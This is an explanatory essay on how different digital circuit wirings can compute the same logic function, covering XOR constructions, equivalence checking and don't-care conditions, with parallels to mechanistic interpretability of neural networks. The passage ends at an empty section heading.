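# Multiple realisability in digital circuits and the limits of explaining behaviour by structure

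## Logic gates, functions and explanation by structure

A function is multiply realisable when different structures can carry it out. Digital circuits provide clear examples. The exclusive-or operation, which yields 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, can be performed by a single purpose-built gate or by several gates of other kinds, and an observer who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which. The same gate can also do different jobs in different circuits. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether mental states are multiply realisable. Engineers, neuroscientists and AI researchers face a practical version of the problem when they can examine a system's parts and want to know what those parts are for.

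### Bits, gates and truth tables

A bit is a quantity with two possible values, 0 and 1. In most electronic circuits a low voltage stands for 0 and a high voltage for 1. A logic gate is a small circuit that takes one or more bits as inputs and produces one bit as output. Its truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs. The NOT gate has one input and reverses it. AND, OR, XOR (exclusive-or) and NAND have two inputs each, so their tables have four rows.

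| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B | A NAND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

NAND is AND followed by NOT. The truth tables for OR and XOR differ only in the last row, where both inputs are 1. Each of the four outputs in a two-input table can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions of two bits. A table for n inputs has 2ⁿ rows, which soon becomes too many to write out as n grows.

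The half adder, which adds two one-bit numbers, is about the smallest combination of logic gates that does something recognisable. Its output needs two digits because 1 + 1 is 2, which is written 10 in binary. The sum bit holds the ones column and the carry bit holds the twos column.

| A + B | Answer in binary | Carry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 + 1 | 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 + 0 | 01 | 0 | 1 |
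| 1 + 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The sum column is the table for XOR and the carry column is the table for AND. So to build a half adder, a designer connects A and B to both an XOR gate and an AND gate, and takes one output from each. It is called a "half" adder because it has no input for a carry from the digit to its right. Two half adders and an OR gate make a full adder, which has that input, and a row of full adders can add numbers of any length.

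The half adder is a combinational circuit, meaning that its output depends only on its present inputs. Sequential circuits also have memory elements such as flip-flops, each of which holds one bit until the next tick of a clock. If the output of an XOR gate is stored in a flip-flop, the stored bit can be fed back as one of the gate's two inputs. When the stored bit is s and the incoming bit is x, the stored bit after the tick is s XOR x. Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 produce the stored bits 1, 1, 0, 1. The stored bit is 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 otherwise. Because an input of 1 switches the stored bit on at the first step and off at the third, a table from present input to output cannot describe this circuit without an extra column for the stored bit.

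### Two senses of "function"

In a half adder, an XOR gate produces the sum bit. In a loop with a flip-flop, the same gate tracks whether the number of 1s received so far is odd or even. Designers also use it as a switchable inverter, because it passes one input through unchanged when the other is 0 and inverts it when the other is 1. The gate has the same truth table in all three uses. Its "function" can therefore mean either that truth table or its role in a particular circuit, such as producing the sum bit.

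A component's truth-table function is the mapping from its inputs to its output, whatever system it sits in. Its role is what it contributes to the work of the system that contains it. The standard philosophical account of roles comes from *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975). On this account, a part's function in a system is whatever it can do that figures in a good explanation of some capacity of the whole system. The heart both pumps and makes noise, but only pumping helps to explain how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen, so pumping is its function. Likewise, an AND gate in a half adder produces a carry bit and a little heat, but only the carry helps to explain how the half adder adds.

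Circuit diagrams are one of Cummins's examples. A symbol in a schematic stands for any physical object with the right capacity, and the lines show how the capacities combine. A part's role is therefore relative both to the system that contains it and to the capacity that someone wants to explain. For example, a worker on an assembly line that makes several products may have a function in making one product but not another.

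This account may look too permissive, because it seems to make throbbing a function of the heart. The circulatory system has a capacity to throb audibly, and the heart's beating explains it. Cummins replied that an analysis into parts is worth giving to the extent that the parts are simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, and that their organisation helps explain what the whole does. The analysis of circulatory noise does poorly on all three criteria. That of a half adder does better, since neither gate can add numbers by itself, and that of a processor does much better still. Cummins conceded that these criteria draw no sharp line. Craver (2001), in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, later tightened the account by tying a part's role to its place in the spatial, temporal and hierarchical organisation of a mechanism.

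Cummins set aside the designer's intentions because brains have no designer, and because the real function of a complicated artefact, such as a computer, may differ from the intended one.

### Three claims about structure

A structural explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by its parts and their connections. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) similarly describe a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. At the level of gates, the parts and connections fully explain why the half adder gives 10 for the inputs 1 and 1: both inputs reach the AND gate, which outputs 1 for two 1s, and the XOR gate, which outputs 0.

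Success of this kind makes it easy to confuse three claims. Determination is the claim that structure and input fix behaviour. Identity is the claim that a function just is a certain structure, so that to be an adder is to have a particular wiring. Inference is the claim that someone who knows the whole structure can work out the function from it.

Determination is not in dispute. For a combinational circuit it takes a few lines to prove. Number the gates so that each one takes its inputs only from the circuit's own inputs or from gates with lower numbers, then calculate the outputs in that order; at no point is there a choice to make. With memory the same argument works one clock tick at a time, provided that the starting state counts as part of what is given. (It also assumes working parts, so "structure" here includes what each gate does as well as where its wires go.)

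The wiring of an adding circuit determines that it adds, but addition is not identical to that wiring, because a circuit wired differently can also add.

Discussions of multiple realisation often blur the difference between identifying a function with a structure and inferring the function from the structure. If ten different wirings all compute XOR, computing XOR can't be identical to having any one of them, but anyone who has one of the wirings can still work out that it computes XOR. Multiple realisation blocks the opposite inference, from function to structure. Cummins remarked that performing a function leaves open how it is performed, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) repeats the point for neural networks. Inferring function from structure is difficult for other reasons, chiefly that one structure is sometimes compatible with several functions.

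The two senses of function also differ in how a function is inferred. An analyst can find a truth table mechanically by trying every input, and the only obstacle is size. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, so its truth table has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows. To find a role, the analyst needs to know what surrounds the part and which capacity of the whole is being explained.

### Reading a chip from its gates

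Engineers have tried to infer what circuits do from their structure. Design normally runs the other way, from a description of behaviour to a circuit. *Unveiling the ISCAS-85 Benchmarks* (Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes, 1999) observes that designers rarely have to reverse this process, but reports doing so to recover the high-level specifications of a popular set of test circuits. People who check chips for malicious alterations face the same task, starting from a netlist, a list of every gate and connection. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of this work, the analyst has to interpret a "sea of gates" by restoring abstractions that design and manufacture removed. The software that turns a design into gates preserves what the design computes, but *RTLREX* (2026) notes that it can obscure the arithmetic and control structure the designer intended.

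Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, automated much of this work. Their programs had no information about module boundaries. For each point in the circuit, the programs listed sets of up to six signals that together determine its value. They then worked out the Boolean function from each set of signals to that point and compared it, ignoring input order, with a library of familiar functions, such as the carry of a full adder, which is 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. This matched groups of gates by what they compute, regardless of their internal wiring. Other programs then looked for matched pieces in arrangements that suggested a larger component, such as a row of one-bit adders.

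Across eight test designs, the method identified the function of between 45% and 93% of the gates. On a much larger chip, with over 375,000 combinational elements, it covered 68% of the gates that remained after simplification. Complete coverage was unlikely because Subramanyan and colleagues targeted only the parts that process data and left out much of the control logic.

In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) report that AI agents can often turn a list of anonymous gates (a netlist) into a compact, readable description, with a formal checker to prove that the two behave identically. A gate-by-gate copy of the netlist would pass the same check, but a reader would learn nothing new from it. Efe and colleagues therefore also measured how far each description replaced individual gates with larger operations, such as a line that adds one to a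 counter in place of a chain of XOR and AND gates. The proof of equivalence establishes the circuit's truth-table function, but a reader needs the more abstract description to see what roles the gates play.

Inferring function from structure often works for chips, probably because the analyst knows exactly what each gate does and because people designed the chip out of counters, adders and registers that other people will recognise.

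### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common function, ReLU, replaces any negative total with 0. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are inputs to the next. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads as well as ordinary units. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the heads and the blocks of units all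 add their outputs to a shared running total, which later layers take as input.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such internal computations produce a network's behaviour. Much of this work involves looking for a subnetwork, a subset of the parts and connections that is supposed to produce one behaviour. (The literature calls this a "circuit", but it is not an electronic circuit.) Researchers test a proposed subnetwork by intervening on the network. In an ablation, they remove a component or overwrite its activation and see what changes. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs and, during one run, replace a component's activation with its activation from the other. If the output shifts accordingly, the component was carrying information about the difference between the inputs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that because the effects of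 components need not simply add up, a full account would require intervening on every subset of n components, which takes 2ⁿ runs.

### Why the weights are not enough

Anyone who has all the weights can calculate the network's output for any input, so its structure determines its behaviour, as a chip's does. But a unit's incoming weights can leave its role unclear. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and two units. One unit computes ReLU(a + b), the other computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output is the first activation minus twice the second. The output is 0 for two 0s, 1 for a single 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 for two 1s, so the network computes XOR. The second unit is active only when both inputs are 1, so it has the truth table of AND, like the carry gate of the half adder. However, its role here is to cancel the first unit's activation of 2 rather than to produce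 a carry, which its outgoing weight of −2 suggests but its incoming weights don't reveal.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes a neural network unit's contribution using two terms from neuroscience. The unit's receptive field is what it responds to, and its projective field is its effect on what lies downstream. Explaining the unit's contribution requires both, but most interpretability methods analyse only activations and so capture only the receptive field.

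With two units, a reader can do all this by hand. Large networks are harder, and not only because of their size. People specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez and colleagues put it, so no engineer chose the parts and the analyst has no library of familiar modules to compare them with. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the learned parameters as implementing algorithms, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. The research problem is to find out which part does what.

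A netlist specifies the gates, but in a language model it is also unclear what should count as a part. A single unit often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and Barez and colleagues describe how researchers have turned instead to "features", which are frequently directions in activation space that involve many units. Even then, a direction that reliably steers a model towards refusing requests may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit, feature or subnetwork as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn.

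Interventions provide useful but limited evidence of a component's function. Neuroscientists have long removed parts of brains to learn what they do, and once tried the same on a microprocessor. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the component performs. The result of an ablation may fit several accounts of that role. It can also understate what a component normally contributes, because after researchers ablate an attention head, later components sometimes partly compensate for its absence. Similarly, Cummins notes that the left kidney has the function of cleaning the blood, although a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it. Hu and colleagues propose stating in advance which operation the component is supposed to perform, and deriving from that which downstream quantities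 an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.

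## Different wirings and input assignments that give the same truth table

The XOR truth table has only four rows, so anyone can check by hand that different circuits produce it. These circuits differ in wiring, meaning which gates they contain and how the gates connect. A designer can also keep the gates and change the input assignment, meaning which signals or constants feed which inputs. Only some of these changes alter the function.

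### Four ways to build XOR

The most direct method starts from the truth table. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Combinational Logic* (2017), a set of undergraduate course notes, shows how to do this for any table by writing an AND term for each row whose output is 1 and joining the terms with OR. XOR outputs 1 in two rows, so this method gives (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B), which we call the two-case circuit.

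A shorter circuit uses the fact that XOR agrees with OR except when both inputs are 1. NAND outputs 0 only in that case, so (A OR B) AND (A NAND B) also computes XOR. *Combinational Circuits* (Lam, 2024) teaches this version, called the OR–NAND circuit below.

It is also possible to use NAND gates alone:

- N1 = A NAND B
- N2 = A NAND N1
- N3 = B NAND N1
- output = N2 NAND N3

Translating the two-case XOR circuit into NAND gates takes five of them, two of which only invert A and B. Hohn (1975), in *Algebraic NAND-NOR Logic Design*, reduced this to four by showing that A NAND (NOT B) equals A NAND (A NAND B). If A is 0, both expressions are 1 whatever B is. If A is 1, A NAND B equals NOT B, so the expressions are the same. The argument also holds with A and B exchanged, so one gate computing A NAND B can replace both inverters. An exhaustive computer search for UVA CS 2102, a University of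 Virginia course, found no XOR circuit with fewer than four NAND gates and only one with four.

The table below gives the signals inside these three circuits for every input.

| A | B | A AND NOT B | NOT A AND B | A OR B | N1 (A NAND B) | N2 | N3 | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
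| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row of the truth table, A XOR B equals (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B). It also equals (A OR B) AND N1, where N1 is A NAND B, and N2 NAND N3, where N2 is A NAND N1 and N3 is B NAND N1.

A lookup table stores the output column 0, 1, 1, 0 and uses A and B to pick an entry. It does this with a selector (engineers usually say "multiplexer"), which copies one of its data inputs to its output depending on its control inputs. A selector with four data inputs can be built from three two-way selectors. B controls the first two. One picks between 0 and 1, so it outputs B, and the other picks between 1 and 0, so it outputs NOT B. A controls the third, which outputs B when A is 0 and NOT B when A is 1. The outputs for 00, 01, 10 and 11 are therefore 0, 1, 1 and 0.

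Depth, in the comparison below, is the largest number of parts a signal passes through from an input to the output.

| Circuit | Parts | Depth | Intermediate signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-case | 5 gates (2 NOT, 2 AND, 1 OR) | 3 | NOT A, NOT B, A AND NOT B, NOT A AND B |
| OR–NAND | 3 gates | 2 | A OR B, A NAND B |
| Four-NAND | 4 gates | 3 | A NAND B, N2, N3 |
| Lookup table | 3 two-way selectors | 2 | B, NOT B |

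Of the four circuits, only the OR–NAND circuit has an intermediate signal that matches A OR B or its inverse. Someone who probed the four-NAND circuit for A OR B would not find it, although the circuit's output is correct in every row of the truth table. But N2 is the inverse of A AND NOT B, and N3 is the inverse of NOT A AND B, so the four-NAND circuit separates the same two cases as the two-case circuit, which is hard to guess from its diagram.

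Gate counts depend on what counts as one gate. In CMOS, the usual technology for chips, basic gates invert their output, so an AND gate is built as a NAND gate followed by an inverter, and an OR gate as a NOR gate (OR followed by NOT) followed by an inverter. A two-input NAND or NOR has four transistors and an inverter has two, so the OR–NAND circuit and the four-NAND circuit both have 16 transistors. The four-NAND circuit's longest path has three inverting stages, one fewer than the OR–NAND circuit's, even though the four-NAND circuit looks deeper in the table.

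Requiring the smallest circuit doesn't pick out a single wiring either. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025), in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, count AND and OR gates and treat NOT as free. By that measure, the smallest circuits for the XOR of n inputs have exactly 3(n − 1) gates. The two-case and OR–NAND circuits for two inputs both meet this minimum, with three gates each. Carmosino and colleagues prove that every smallest circuit for n inputs is a tree of n − 1 blocks, each of which computes two-input XOR or its inverse. This constrains the structure strongly, but it still allows 4,862 tree shapes for ten inputs, not counting the different ways to build each block.

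### AND from NAND gates and from NOR gates

To make AND from NAND gates, a designer computes A NAND B and feeds the result to both inputs of a second NAND gate, which inverts it. The NOR version uses three gates, wired as (A NOR A) NOR (B NOR B). NOR outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0, so A NOR A is NOT A, and B NOR B is NOT B. When A and B are both 1, both of these signals are 0 and the last gate outputs 1. In the other three rows of the truth table, at least one of them is 1 and the last gate outputs 0. The two circuits have no intermediate signal in common, since one contains A NAND B and the other contains NOT A and NOT B.

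NAND is universal: NAND gates alone can compute any truth table. The University of Iowa's *NAND and NOR are universal gates* outlines the proof. The recipe of one AND term per row shows that AND, OR and NOT are enough for any table. NAND can replace each of them because A NAND A is NOT A, the two-gate circuit above is AND, and (NOT A) NAND (NOT B) is A OR B. A similar argument works for NOR. The Apollo Guidance Computer contained only NOR gates, about 5,600 of them in its later versions. A list of the gate types in a machine can therefore reveal almost nothing about what the machine computes.

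### Changing the inputs and keeping the gates

A two-way selector has one control input and two data inputs, D0 and D1. It outputs D0 when the control is 0 and D1 when the control is 1. With A as the control, its function depends on what the designer connects to D0 and D1.

| D0 | D1 | Output when A = 0 | Output when A = 1 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0 | B | A AND B |
| B | 1 | B | 1 | A OR B |
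| B | NOT B | B | NOT B | A XOR B |

The selector can compute all 16 functions of A and B. For a given value of A, the output can depend only on B, so it must be 0, 1, B or NOT B. Four choices for D0 and four for D1 make 16 combinations, and each gives a different function. The selector's own truth table, which has eight rows because the selector has three inputs, stays the same. So an analyst who has identified a part as a selector still has to check what is connected to its inputs to know whether it computes AND or XOR.

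A selector with control A, written out in gates, is (NOT A AND D0) OR (A AND D1). When D0 is B and D1 is NOT B, this is the two-case circuit. So whether the lookup table has a different wiring from the two-case circuit depends partly on whether one counts the wiring inside its selectors.

Larger selectors make the same flexibility practical. MIT OpenCourseWare describes an eight-way selector that computes the carry of a full adder from eight constants. To get another three-input function, a designer changes only the constants. Programmable chips use this principle, so users can decide after manufacture what the hardware will compute. The number of constants doubles with every extra input, which limits a single table to about five or six inputs.

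Constants also change what ordinary gates do. An XOR gate with 1 on one input inverts the signal on the other, and with 0 it passes that signal through unchanged. Lam includes a circuit that uses this switchable inverter to add when a control bit D is 0 and subtract when D is 1. In binary arithmetic with a fixed number of digits, B − A equals B + (A with every bit inverted) + 1. A row of XOR gates, each with D on one input, can invert the bits of A when D is 1, and D can also supply the extra 1 as a carry into the lowest digit. The adder itself works the same way for both operations. For 7 − 5 in four bits, the circuit adds 0111, 1010 and 1 to get 10010. Dropping the fifth digit leaves 0010, which is 2.

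### Four classes of two-input functions

Swapping the inputs of an AND gate or an XOR gate does not change its truth table. Inverting both inputs of an XOR gate doesn't either, because NOT A and NOT B differ exactly when A and B differ. Inverting only one input of XOR gives XNOR, which is 1 when A and B are equal. Inverting any input of an AND gate changes its table. Inverting both gives NOR, and inverting only B gives A AND NOT B.

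For a two-input function, a designer can choose whether to swap the inputs, invert A, invert B and invert the output, which gives 16 combinations of changes. Functions that turn into one another under these changes belong to the same NPN class, named for negation of inputs, permutation of inputs and negation of the output. The 16 two-input functions fall into four such classes. Correale, Leone and colleagues needed this kind of classification for their models of gene regulation in *Computational core and fixed-point organisation in Boolean networks*.

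| Class | Members | Size | Number of 1s in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0, 1 | 2 | 0 or 4 |
| One input only | A, NOT A, B, NOT B | 4 | 2 |
| AND–OR | AND, OR, NAND, NOR, A AND NOT B, NOT A AND B, A OR NOT B, NOT A OR B | 8 | 1 or 3 |
| XOR | XOR, XNOR | 2 | 2 |

Correale and colleagues picture a three-input function as a cube whose eight corners are coloured according to the output. For two inputs the cube becomes a square. Swapping or inverting inputs turns the square or flips it over, and inverting the output exchanges the two colours. A function in the AND–OR class has one corner that differs in colour from the other three. In XOR and XNOR, diagonally opposite corners match. A one-input function has one colour along one side and the other along the opposite side, and a constant has a single colour. None of these operations can convert one of these four patterns into another.

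The size of a class depends on how many of the 16 combinations leave a member unchanged. Two combinations leave AND unchanged, doing nothing and swapping the inputs, so its class has 16 ÷ 2 = 8 members. Eight leave XOR unchanged, because inverting one input and the output together also preserves its table. Its class therefore has 16 ÷ 8 = 2 members.

Any gate in the AND–OR class can therefore replace any other if inverters are added where needed. For example, an OR gate with inverters on both inputs and on its output has the same truth table as an AND gate. OR is the dual of AND, which means that exchanging 0 and 1 throughout AND's table gives OR's table. Adding inverters can't turn a single XOR gate into an AND gate, or the reverse.

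A designer who can use several gates can build XOR from AND-type gates and inverters, as in the two-case circuit, but can't build AND from any number of XOR gates and inverters. From inputs A and B, XOR gates and inverters can produce only constants, A, B, A XOR B and the inverses of these. All of these functions have an even number of 1s in their truth tables, while AND has one.

Classes become more useful as the number of inputs grows. Filmus reports in *NPN equivalence classes of Boolean functions* that there are 222 classes for four inputs and 616,126 for five, compared with 65,536 and about 4.3 billion separate functions. *Classifying Functions with Exact Synthesis* explains that every member of a class needs the same number of gates when any two-input gate is allowed, so a search for the smallest circuits has to cover only one member of each class. The programs that Subramanyan and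 colleagues used to identify pieces of a chip used part of this idea by ignoring the order of inputs.

### Speed, area and power

Circuits with the same truth table are logically interchangeable, so designers choose among them on other grounds, such as size and speed. MIT OpenCourseWare compares three ways to compute the AND of four inputs with a particular library of gates. A single AND gate is the smallest, at 20 square microns, and takes 160 picoseconds. A NAND gate followed by an inverter takes 90 picoseconds but is larger. Two NAND gates that feed a NOR gate take 80 picoseconds and are slightly larger still.

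The single AND gate consists of a NAND gate followed by an inverter. It is slower than a separate NAND gate and inverter because the library's designers gave it narrower transistors to save space, so even circuits with identical wiring can differ in speed. The slower version is often the better choice, because only the path with the longest delay limits a chip's speed.

The best arrangement can also depend on the surrounding circuit. Three two-input AND gates can combine four inputs in a chain, with a delay of three gates, or in a tree, with a delay of two. The tree is faster when all the inputs arrive together, but if input D arrives well after the others, a chain that uses D last is faster because D passes through one gate instead of two.

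Designers may keep a gate that the truth table doesn't require because it can prevent wasted power. A selector with control C and data inputs A and B can be built as (A AND NOT C) OR (B AND C). Suppose A and B are both 1 and C falls from 1 to 0. The output should stay at 1, but B AND C switches off immediately, and A AND NOT C switches on only after the inverter has responded, so the output briefly drops to 0. This glitch can spread through later gates, and every needless change uses power. Adding a third term, A AND B, holds the output at 1 during the switch. The extra gate changes no row of the truth table, so an analyst who considered only settled outputs would conclude that it does nothing.

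### Proving that two circuits are equivalent

Software that optimises a circuit design can make mistakes, so engineers need to check that the new circuit computes the same function as the old one. Comparing truth tables row by row is impractical for a circuit as large as a 32-bit adder.

The standard way to check whether two circuits have the same truth table is to combine them into a larger circuit called a miter. Both circuits receive the same inputs, and their outputs go to an XOR gate. Because XOR outputs 1 when its inputs differ, the circuits are equivalent exactly when no input makes the miter output 1. (If each circuit has several outputs, the miter has an XOR gate for each pair of corresponding outputs and an OR gate to combine the results.) To check whether such an input exists, the engineer uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for variable values that satisfy a list of logical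 conditions.

*Combinational Equivalence Checking* (Könighofer, 2023) explains how to write that list. Each wire becomes a variable, and each gate contributes a few conditions. An AND gate with inputs p and q and output x contributes three: if x is 1 then p is 1, if x is 1 then q is 1, and if p and q are both 1 then x is 1. A last condition requires the miter's output to be 1. The list grows in proportion to the number of gates, whereas a truth table doubles in length with each added input.

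Könighofer and Pranger's lecture slides *Combinational Equivalence Checking* (2022) apply the method to the OR–NAND and two-case circuits for XOR. Suppose the OR–NAND circuit outputs 1 and the two-case circuit outputs 0. Then A OR B and A NAND B are both 1. If A is 1, B must be 0 for A NAND B to be 1, so A AND NOT B is 1 and the two-case circuit outputs 1, which is a contradiction. If A is 0, B must be 1 for A OR B to be 1, so NOT A AND B is 1, which gives the same contradiction. Now suppose the two-case circuit outputs 1 and the OR–NAND circuit outputs 0. One input must be 1 and the other 0, so A OR B and A NAND B are both 1 and the OR–NAND circuit outputs 1, which is again a contradiction. The circuits therefore can't disagree, so they are equivalent. If they were not, the solver would find an input on which they differ, and the engineer could use it to track down the error.

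For this proof, the two wirings need to match only at their inputs and outputs, but matching internal signals make it much quicker. According to *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025), most current checkers first simulate both circuits on sample inputs to find internal signals that might be equal. They then prove those equalities one at a time, working from the inputs towards the outputs, and use them to simplify the rest of the proof. In a comparison of the OR–NAND circuit with the four-NAND circuit, A NAND B would be a matching signal.

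Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*, describe two things that make it hard to check whether two circuits are equivalent. Optimisation can rearrange the logic so heavily that few internal signals still match, and some designs, such as arithmetic units, contain many XOR gates. A 0 on one input of an AND gate fixes its output, so a solver can skip the other input, but the output of an XOR gate always depends on both. Zhu and colleagues made checking easier by grouping the gates of both circuits into small lookup tables, which removed the signals inside each group from the problem. They chose the groups so that matching signals stayed visible at the edges. Across five solvers, this improved a score based on running time by 83.3% on average.

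Designers do not always need two circuits to have the same truth table. Greaves (2016) notes that engineers are normally interested in only some of the possible input combinations, and two circuits that agree on those may differ on the rest.

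## Components with different truth tables that do the same job

A designer can sometimes replace a gate with one that has a different truth table without changing what the circuit does, because the surrounding gates limit which input combinations reach it and when its output affects the result. So a gate's role doesn't even determine its truth table. The circuit for a full adder's carry output is small enough to check this for every combination of inputs.

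### The carry path of a full adder

A full adder adds three bits: A, B and Cin, the carry from the digit to the right. Its carry output is 1 when at least two of the three are 1. Ontario Tech University's *Creating Circuits on the Breadboard*, a guide for a student lab, gives the usual formula:

carry = (A AND B) OR (Cin AND (A XOR B))

A carry arises when A and B are both 1, or when exactly one of them is 1 and Cin is also 1. In the table below, G stands for A AND B, and T stands for Cin AND (A XOR B). If a designer replaces the XOR in T with OR, T becomes T′, which stands for Cin AND (A OR B).

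| A | B | Cin | G | T | T′ | G OR T (correct carry) | G XOR T | G OR T′ | G XOR T′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
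| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An XOR gate can replace the final OR gate. Their outputs differ only when both inputs are 1, and G and T are never both 1, because G requires A and B to be equal and T requires them to differ. In the lab guide, students add a separate chip for the single OR gate, but a standard XOR chip contains four gates and a full adder needs only two of them, so a spare XOR gate could replace the extra chip.

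Alternatively, the designer can keep the final OR and replace the inner XOR with OR. These gates give different outputs only when A and B are both 1. In that case G is 1, so the final OR outputs 1 whatever its other input is.

Making both replacements produces an error when A, B and Cin are all 1. G and T′ are then both 1, so the final XOR outputs 0. The sum bit is 1, so the adder outputs 01 (1) for 1 + 1 + 1 instead of 11 (3). Each replacement removes the condition that made the other one safe. The final XOR works only if it never receives two 1s, and the inner OR can cause it to receive them.

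Whether OR can replace the inner XOR gate also depends on what else uses that gate's output. Most full adders use A XOR B again to calculate the sum bit, as (A XOR B) XOR Cin. If one gate supplies both paths, replacing it with OR leaves the carry correct but makes the sum wrong for some inputs. For 1 + 1 + 0, the sum bit would be 1 instead of 0. With the rest of the circuit unchanged, no other two-input truth table works in place of either AND gate in the carry path.

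### Don't-care conditions

Engineers call an input combination a don't-care if a component may output either 0 or 1 for it. Lee, Riener and colleagues (2020) define three kinds in *Simulation-Guided Boolean Resubstitution*. One kind, external don't-cares, comes from how people use the whole circuit. For example, a circuit that displays decimal digits may receive each digit as four bits, which leaves six of the 16 patterns unused. Each unused pattern doubles the number of acceptable truth tables for an output, so each output of this circuit has 2⁶ = 64.

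Satisfiability don't-cares are input combinations that the rest of the circuit never produces at a component's inputs. If an AND gate and an OR gate share the same inputs, the AND gate can't output 1 while the OR gate outputs 0, so a later gate fed by both never receives that combination. Observability don't-cares are cases where inverting a component's output would not change any of the circuit's outputs. In the carry path, the final OR has a satisfiability don't-care because G and T are never both 1. The inner XOR has an observability don't-care because its output can't affect the carry when A and B are both 1.

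Mishchenko and Brayton (2007), in *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization*, describe how a design program can find these conditions. The program uses a miter to compare the circuit with a copy that has an inverter after the gate in question, and a SAT solver searches for inputs on which the two versions' outputs differ. For each one found, the program records the combination at the gate's own inputs as one for which the gate's output matters. Any combination not recorded by the end of the search is a don't-care. For the inner XOR, inverting the output changes the carry when Cin is 1 and at least one of A and B is 0. It never changes the carry when A and B are both 1, so that combination is a don't-care.

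In practice, the program first tries random inputs. These often reveal every combination that matters, so the solver only has to prove that the list is complete. In a very large circuit, the program examines just a few layers of logic around each gate. It may miss some don't-cares this way, but it can safely use the ones it finds.

Mishchenko and Brayton warn that a circuit may give wrong outputs if a program finds the don't-cares of several gates and then uses them independently, as in the double replacement above. Earlier programs avoided the problem by using a smaller set of don't-cares that were safe to combine. Mishchenko and Brayton's program finds all the don't-cares of one gate and rewrites that gate before analysing the next. On a benchmark circuit called dalu, it reduced the number of literals (appearances of variables in the circuit's formulas) from 2,976 to 1,741, compared with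 2,140 for the earlier method.

With this procedure, the order in which gates are replaced can determine which gates end up in the circuit. A program that first changes the final OR of the carry path to an XOR must then keep the inner XOR, while one that first changes the inner XOR to an OR must keep the final OR.

Lee and colleagues use don't-cares to replace a gate with an existing signal in the circuit or a simple combination of such signals. As in equivalence checking, their program simulates the circuit to find candidate replacements, and a SAT solver checks each one. If the solver finds an input on which the new circuit would fail, the program adds that input to its tests. The program reduced circuit size by 41% more than an earlier method that was limited to the neighbourhood of each gate. Searching a larger area raised the figure to 74%.

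The don't-cares inside the full adder follow from its logic, so the XOR at the end of the carry path is safe for all eight inputs. In *ReducedLUT*, Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues (2024) use a less certain kind, based on training data. They worked with small neural networks whose units are implemented as lookup tables on programmable chips. They ran the training data through each network and marked every table entry that no example used. Their program could then change those entries to make parts of a table resemble one another, so that the chip needed to store less. This reduced one network from 4,387 of the chip's physical lookup tables to 2,895, compared with 3,299 for compression without don't-cares. Test accuracy stayed at 72.525%, and fell only to 72.494% when the unused entries were given random values. But a future input could use an entry that no training example did, so the method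 relies on new data being similar to the training data.

### One gate type in several roles

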